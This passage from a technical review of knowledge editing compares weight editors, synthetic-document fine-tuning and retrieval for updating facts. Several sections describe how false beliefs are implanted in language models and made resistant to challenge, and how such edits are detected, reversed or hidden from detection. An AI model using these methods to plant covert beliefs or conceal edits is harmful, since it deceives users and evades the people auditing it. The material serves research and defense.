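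The paper attributes this to a shortcut that the edit creates from the subject to the new answer, bypassing the words between them. It compares editing to an adversarial attack, such as a small, meaningless change to a picture of a panda that makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that produces a chosen output, and neither requires the change to reflect the meaning of the input. The analogy shows that a shortcut is possible, but it isn't evidence that edits use one.

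The way these editors choose their keys gives better support. Because the key depends only on the subject, the edit adds the same vector at "Darrieux" in both prompts. Only later layers can take the "not" into account, and the search for the target value never tested a negated prompt. An editor could include negated prompts in the search, so the result doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that the goals of precise editing and full use of meaning conflict.

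Other causes may contribute. The paper gives no scores for unedited models on negated prompts. If the original model already continued "is not" with "French", the edit replaced one wrong answer with another and didn't change how the model handles negation. The 2,000 edits may also have made the models more likely to produce short answers like those used in the edits. Repeating the test with single edits would show how much of the failure comes from accumulated changes.

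Wiki-CounterFact is an exception to the claim that every method collapses on every dataset, since Llama produced the new object after "not" in at most 8.2% of cases. The exception is weaker under the lenient scoring, where the new object was still more probable than the old one in 76% to 81% of negated prompts. The edit may therefore have the same effect on this dataset as on the others, but with some third word as the most probable answer.

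In another of the paper's tests, edited models judged statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. On CounterFact, Llama answered "true" 46% to 77% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so 27% to 37% of the time. An edit that makes "English" more probable doesn't directly make "true" more probable, so some drop is unsurprising. The test also includes no false statements, so a model that generally tends to answer "true" would score well. This may explain why EMMET scored 74.1% on MQuAKE with Qwen, although the model gave the new answer to only 38.2% of the ordinary prompts.

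### Measuring belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a broader set of tests. They use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. Their 24 false facts fall into four groups:

| Group | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |
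| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting details and consequences. This avoids some of the ambiguity of a bare triple, because the description can specify which other facts change. They then used three methods to implant the facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

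For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit. The remaining method, synthetic document fine-tuning, builds on a procedure that Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described in April 2025. A language model plans document types such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises documents that treat the fact as true. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each set came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

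Training on the synthetic documents alone made models bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. Adding the web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model saw but wasn't trained to predict. The model could then associate mentioning the fact with the tag.

### Using the fact without being asked about it

One egregiously false fact was that bakers recommend 450°F for cakes instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The false temperature doesn't appear in these requests, but the answers should reflect it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

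Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the false facts in such tasks, though less reliably for egregiously false ones. Editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. For example, the model was given the false fact that traders unconsciously favor prices based on Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the model trained on synthetic documents cited this effect, while the model edited with AlphaEdit gave ordinary advice.

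The variety of the documents seems to matter. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, it did about as well on direct questions but considerably worse on indirect ones.

### Resistance to challenge

Slocum and colleagues pressured the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find errors in a text containing the false fact, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

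Prompting and AlphaEdit did poorly in these tests. After the warning, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the 2022 amendment. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, and it argued for this result throughout the debate. Egregiously false facts held up less well. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

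In a separate test with six facts and Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently reduce agreement with the false facts, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question firmly held facts, so the result could differ for later models.

Evidence in the prompt had a much larger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true fact, agreement with the false one fell substantially. A false account misled the unedited model about as easily. Implanted facts are therefore about as vulnerable to documents in the prompt as ordinary knowledge is, which matters for any model that can search the web.

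A model could also repeat a false fact because it is playing a role. When Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a fact was true, it kept up the pretense well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinize its answers. It also gave up many of the plausible false facts when a wrong answer would have caused harm, whereas the model trained on documents usually didn't. Simple pretending therefore doesn't explain the results well.

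Even so, labeling the documents as fake did surprisingly little to stop the model from believing them. A notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, weakened belief only in the egregiously false facts. Implanting failed completely only when the researchers trained the model on chats in which a system prompt told it to pretend.

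### What probes find inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, on 200 true and false statements about other topics. After prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false, again with egregious facts as the main exception. The prompted model abandoned its facts under pressure, so this result alone can't show that a model holds a fact firmly. The probe may detect only what the model treats as true in the current context.

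They therefore tried to train a probe that could separate implanted false facts from genuine ones. They inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they hadn't trained the model on, and tested the probe on each fact after training it on the other 59. The probe recognized most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

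The model doesn't necessarily reject a fact that a probe can detect. Words expressing surprise were far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on traces of this style.

Across the tests, synthetic documents worked best for facts that the unedited model already rated as fairly plausible. The probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted later success well, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. Success is therefore least impressive for events after the training data ended, because the unedited model often already assigned the false version a higher probability than the true one.

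### How fair the comparison with AlphaEdit is

AlphaEdit, which limits its changes to directions that ordinary keys barely use, was designed for short triples. To use it, Slocum and colleagues split each description into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite them with a subject, an old object and a new object. Some claims fit this form badly, such as the Kansas amendment passing by a surprisingly narrow margin. Short rewrites lost the context that connected the claims, while long ones mixed too much other information into the key. Adding many more rewrites of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

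The appendix also describes the edits as changing the "up-projection" matrix, the first of the two MLP matrices, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit normally change the second. This may only be an error in the description, but if the edits did change the first matrix, the poor results would be less informative about AlphaEdit.

The comparison is good evidence that AlphaEdit is unsuited to inserting a detailed story. It is weaker evidence about how well a successful triple edit would resist questioning, because many of the stories were never properly inserted. A fairer test would give both methods the same simple facts and challenge only those the model had learned.

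### Later tests of implanted facts

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found a narrower effect. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's attitude on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behavior in other tasks. Training on political conversations did affect behavior. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Slocum and colleagues, whose tasks required the implanted fact. A model may use a fact it has learned about factory farming in a calculation and still recommend the same meals.

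*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to avoid training a new model for every fact. It trains one model on 200 to 500 synthetic documents for each of many facts, with the relevant fact always listed in the system prompt. This is meant to make the model treat any fact listed there as true. The method worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model abandoned the facts after several turns of push-back. Models trained separately on 10,000 documents per fact held up better.

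Researchers still disagree about how to measure belief in language models. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of the earlier results on synthetic documents and argues that models have belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that a researcher can check. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that checking an implanted belief is about as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes, because role-play and context changes can affect the answers in both cases.

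### Detecting and undoing an edit

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether anyone has edited it. If they have a copy of the original weights, they can easily detect a single ROME edit. Subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves ROME's rank-one change $\Delta$, whose rows are all multiples of $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$. Multiplying a nonzero row by $C$ therefore gives the direction of the key. In the two-dimensional example from the ROME section, the row $(0.2,\,0.8)$ becomes $(0.8,\,0.8)$, which points the same way as $k = (1,1)$. They could then run likely subjects through the model to see which one produces a key in that direction. Subtracting $\Delta$ from the edited matrix undoes the edit exactly.

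Edited facts are harder to find without the original weights. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognize them from a model's hidden states and output probabilities, given a prompt about the suspected fact. *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (2025), by the same group, uses the edited weights instead. It reports that ROME leaves recognizable patterns in the matrix. The group could usually identify the new object without the edit prompt, and they could restore most of the original answers. A large MEMIT batch mixes many edits in the same matrices, so individual facts should be harder to separate.

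Document training also leaves traces. Slocum and colleagues ran a small model on 2,000 samples of unrelated web text before and after the training and compared its hidden states. When they converted the average difference into words, many concerned the implanted fact. Mixing more ordinary text into the training data weakened this signal. If the fact is stored in separate LoRA matrices, removing them restores the original model, unless someone has merged them into the weights and discarded the originals.

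An investigator who can only talk to the model can also ask whether it holds any surprising beliefs. This question often led the model to name the implanted fact, probably because the training documents had described that fact as surprising. Someone trying to hide an edit could remove such wording from the documents.

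## Editing, retrieval or retraining for keeping a model current (2025 and 2026)

Instead of using a weight editor, an operator can store new facts as text and retrieve the relevant ones for each question, continue training the model on new text, or train a new model on more recent data.

| Option | Work for a new fact | Extra work per query | If the stored text is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Add a text to the store | A search and a longer prompt | The model gives the old answer |
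| Weight editing | Compute a weight change | None | The new fact remains in the weights |
| Further training | Prepare examples and train on them | None | The new fact remains in the weights |
| Full retraining | Train a new model | None | The new fact remains in the weights |

The main comparisons from 2025 and 2026 leave out full retraining, so they can't show how much accuracy the cheaper options give up.

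### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit from real changes to Wikidata. Their program compares successive copies of the database and turns the differences into test questions:

1. It separates new or changed triples from unchanged ones. It discards triples with very long names or non-Roman characters, and cases where one subject and relation have several objects.
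2. It pairs each change with a similar triple that has a different object, to test locality.
3. It joins changes that share an entity. For example, (podcast, named after, iPod) and (iPod, manufacturer, Apple) together give a two-step question that doesn't mention the iPod. About 3.9% of the changes could be joined.
4. Language models write the questions and reword them, sometimes in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.
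5. A last filter checks that each question names the subject and relation without giving away the answer.

The first version covers February to July 2024 in eight intervals and has 506,035 questions with answers. The five models in the study, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, failed on 82% of them before any update.

Wikidata sometimes changes because someone adds an old fact, not because something new has happened. For example, one question in the benchmark is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the 12th century. The benchmark therefore mixes recent events with obscure older facts, and only 10,409 of its questions have dates that would help to separate them.

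Thede and colleagues compared ROME, its corrected version R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE with retrieval and with LoRA fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, the first three editors collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's within 10,000 edits.

The retrieval method stored every question with its answer and added the two most similar entries to the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions, as expected, because the store contained them. It was 78.6% on rewordings and 66.2% on questions in a character's voice, far above any of the editing methods.

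Retrieval also had a form of forgetting, even without any weight changes. As the store grew, newer entries displaced older ones in the search results, and accuracy on rewordings of the older facts fell. Accuracy on two-step questions hardly improved. The search found the first fact less than half the time and both facts in only 10% of cases, probably because the question leaves out the entity that connects them. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models did about as well as they would have with only the first.

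MeLLo avoids the search problem by splitting the question into steps, but this takes more calls to the model. Fu and colleagues (2026) address the other problem by training a model to reason over edited facts, then supplying new facts through retrieval without further training. They report that a single round of training worked across six kinds of editing task on three open models.

LoRA fine-tuning also beat the specialized editing methods. Its accuracy held for roughly the first 100,000 updates and then declined, eventually to the starting level or below. Thede and colleagues reduced this forgetting by merging, or averaging the new LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each interval. The merged model learned less at first but overtook ordinary LoRA after about 100,000 updates and forgot little. Neither version slows queries, so Thede and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning matches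 or beats specialized editing methods when an operator can't accept slower answers.

The comparison favors fine-tuning in one respect, because LoRA made ten passes over all the facts in an interval, between 27,000 and 122,000 at a time, while the editors processed them in sequence. Some later editors avoid the collapse. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, UltraEdit and StableEdit kept most of 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits. Retrieval did better on reworded questions, but it was tested with other models and possibly scored differently.

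### SCR: checking whether the stored text is relevant

SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, proposed as an alternative to model editing, adds a relevance check to retrieval:

1. A retriever finds the stored texts most similar to the question.
2. The language model judges whether they are relevant.
3. If they are, the model answers with these texts in its prompt. Otherwise it answers the question alone.

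Suppose the store contains "The president of the United States is Donald Trump". For the question "Which party does the current president of the United States belong to?", the model should classify the text as relevant and combine it with the fact, learned in training, that Trump is a Republican. If the retriever returns the same text for a question about the president of France, the model should ignore it and answer as it would have without it. SCR needs no training, and an operator can correct a fact by rewriting one sentence. But it can make the same routing errors as other memory-based editors if the search misses a text or the model misclassifies its relevance.

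To show why an alternative was needed, He and colleagues tested ten editors on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They applied 1,301 zsRE facts one at a time and, separately, 839 false facts about popular subjects. A generated answer counted as correct if the right answer appeared within its first 30 tokens. ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MEND ended with reliability close to zero. GRACE kept more than 90% of the edits but rarely answered reworded questions correctly. WISE did best on rewordings, scoring 21% and 24% on the two datasets, and was the only editor with noticeable portability, at about 10%.

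Some of the portability labels may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The expected answer for his country's currency correctly changes to the Syrian pound, but the expected citizenship for the alias "Di Caprio" is still the USA. Unless this is a misprint, the test penalizes editing methods for a successful edit.

### A model that reasons its way back to the old fact

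Ren and colleagues extended the comparison to more models, including a reasoning model. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether the generated answers had the same meaning as the correct ones. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after a sequence of zsRE edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Unrelated questions | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
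| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% | 6.47 |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.25 |
| WISE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.50 |
| GRACE | 38.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 15.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 24.16 |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% | 60.19 |

The averages understate the methods' performance because the column for unrelated questions measures correct answers, and the unedited model answers only 15.5% of them correctly. A method that made every edit perfectly and changed nothing else would average about 79. SCR's main weakness is portability, since the model used the new fact correctly in fewer than half of the questions that depended on it.

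The test favors SCR in two ways. All three of SCR's developers are among the paper's authors, so the evaluation isn't independent. The reliability scores are also whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 facts, and finding the right text among 100 is much easier than among the half million in WikiBigEdit. Neither point is likely to explain a gap of 36 points, but the gap could be smaller with more texts to search.

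AlphaEdit did better on the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it averaged 35.5. When Ren and colleagues examined individual answers from the reasoning model, they found that an edit could make it produce the right next token, but the reasoning that followed often returned to the outdated fact. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president might then state that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and took office in 2021, and answer that Biden is president. This happens because the edit changes one association, and a long chain of reasoning draws on many others that still support the old answer.

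In other cases, the model kept the new answer and invented a plausible explanation for it, or stopped addressing the question. Slocum and colleagues had found that longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken false facts implanted with synthetic documents. Those documents also described the fact's background and consequences, so the model's other associations were more likely to support it.

Ren and colleagues also tested how well the methods handle events, using ELKEN, a dataset in which one event changes several facts about several entities. They represented each event as a set of questions and answers. Most weight editors did poorly even with a single event and almost completely failed after a sequence of them. AlphaEdit, the strongest weight editor on single facts, did much worse on events. SCR had the best results in nearly every setting. This fits the results for long texts, where putting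 the text in the prompt also worked better than splitting it into triples.

### Time per edit and time per query

He and colleagues timed the editors on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Editor | Seconds per edit | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| MEND (after its training) | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 2.68 | 1.67 |
| GRACE | 4.33 | 1.65 |
| MEMIT | 9.73 | 1.66 |
| ROME | 12.02 | 1.64 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.10 | 1.78 |
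| WISE | 21.16 | 1.70 |

Adding a text to a store takes almost no computation by comparison. Ren and colleagues found that the time per edit generally rises as methods move from text to vectors and then to weights. Query time shows the opposite pattern, because editing the original weights adds no work when a question arrives, whereas SCR has to search the store, judge the result and read a longer prompt. No method in their tests was among the fastest at both editing and answering. In WikiBigEdit, query time at most doubled after all the updates.

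Which option uses less computing overall depends on how many questions people ask. If retrieval adds 1.66 seconds to every query, its total time exceeds the 9.73 seconds of a MEMIT edit after about six queries. For 1,000 new facts, it would exceed the editing time after about 6,000 queries on any subject, since the search runs for all of them. A busy service would pass that number quickly. This calculation assumes that the edits work, but MEMIT's edits did not last through the long sequences in either study.

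### Synapse: training on invented news

Retrieval leaves the model itself out of date. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tried to put whole events into the weights with a training method called Synapse. They also built a benchmark, ParallelEvents, with 41 groups of linked events set between 2030 and 2035. In one group, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan and causes floods in Okinawa. Language models generated the events based on the structure of real events in Wikidata, and people checked them for contradictions and corrected about 35% of the entities.

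Invented future events avoid two problems with older tests. Real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming prime minister, may already be in the training data of models released later. False facts, such as the United Kingdom being part of Oceania, conflict with much of what a model has learned. Zheng and colleagues counted the Wikipedia articles in which a fact's subject and original object appear together. In MQuAKE-CF, 38% of the pairs appeared together in at least 1,000 articles, compared with 10% in CounterFact and 0.4% in ParallelEvents. Low scores on false facts may therefore understate how well a method would handle real news.

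Synapse trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the text of news articles that GPT-4.1 writes about the events. In the second, it trains on questions that GPT-4.1 writes, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer includes a chain of reasoning, and the rejected one is an outdated fact, a made-up one or an unnecessary refusal. For questions about unknown events or unspecified details, the preferred answer is a refusal.

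The second stage uses direct preference optimization, which compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference copy, $\pi_0$. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log S\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

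where $S$ is the logistic function. The first term falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The second directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, so the model can't reduce the loss only by making the rejected answer less likely. Half of the question data comes from a general collection that helps the model keep its other abilities.

The main test inserted 542 facts. The comparison methods put new facts in the prompt, while Synapse had to answer without any of the source text.

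| Model | Facts in the prompt | Synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 53.7% | 79.1% |

The average gain is about 14 points, but much of it comes from Gemma. With the facts in the prompt, models answered 90.9% of the simple questions correctly but only 32.7% of the questions about an event's consequences. Synapse did much better on consequences and worse on simple questions, largely because it got exact numbers such as wind speeds wrong. Adding ten retrieved facts to its prompt removed this weakness and gave the highest overall accuracy.

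Part of Synapse's advantage probably comes from training models not to refuse questions about events they have learned. The prompted models refused 44% of the questions about consequences. The 2034 setting may encourage refusals, because a cautious model can decline to discuss a future year even when the prompt describes it. Questions about last month's news might produce fewer refusals and a smaller advantage for Synapse.

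The update had modest but uneven side effects. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell from 44.5% to 43.8%, but the model followed instructions better. Without the general data, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell to 40.4%. OLMo correctly declined to answer 65.9% of unanswerable questions, down from 77.1%, so the update made it more likely to invent answers.

Synapse also needs far more preparation than a weight edit. For 542 facts, GPT-4.1 wrote 210 articles totaling about 235,000 words, and about 28,000 pairs of answers, roughly 52 per fact. The largest test covered only 1,536 facts. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reported in November 2026 that the researchers had not yet tested Synapse as a system for continuously adding real news.

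### A language model that rewrites weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators described an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read and changed the weights of smaller models directly, without gradient descent. It changed 131,072 weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016% of the total, and raised the model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026). Hindustan Times describes the change as the repair of a known bug. The experiment therefore shows that a small weight change can restore an ability, but it doesn't show that Astra can add a fact. The paper also warns that a search for changes that raise the score could produce such an edit without any understanding of the weights. In follow-up tests reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space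 Programming* (2026), models wrote small game-playing networks, which is also a different task from updating knowledge.

### Deployed models and the remaining uses of weight editing

Developers of commercial models usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data ends. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a cutoff of September 2024, so its built-in knowledge was almost a year old at launch. Many products fill the gap with web search. Inc. Russia reports that developers rely on search tools, external databases and updates to the models, which can cost millions of dollars. None of the studies compared here describes a commercial service that keeps its facts current with ROME, MEMIT or a similar editor.

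Changing a model's weights still has an advantage when the model must work without a store of facts, such as when a company distributes it as a single file or runs it on a device with no network connection and little room for long prompts. It also suits services that answer many questions per update and can't accept slower responses. In principle, it could help with questions that don't resemble the stored text, because the model doesn't have to find a document first. Synapse provides some evidence of this, but ordinary editors rarely deliver this benefit because of their low portability.

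Fine-tuning, including the LocFT-BF method of Yang and colleagues, offers the same advantages. This leaves a narrower use for editors such as AlphaEdit and UltraEdit, which don't need to retrain on all earlier requests. They can make sense for a few urgent corrections to short facts, when the operator can test related answers and later replace the edits with a new round of training.
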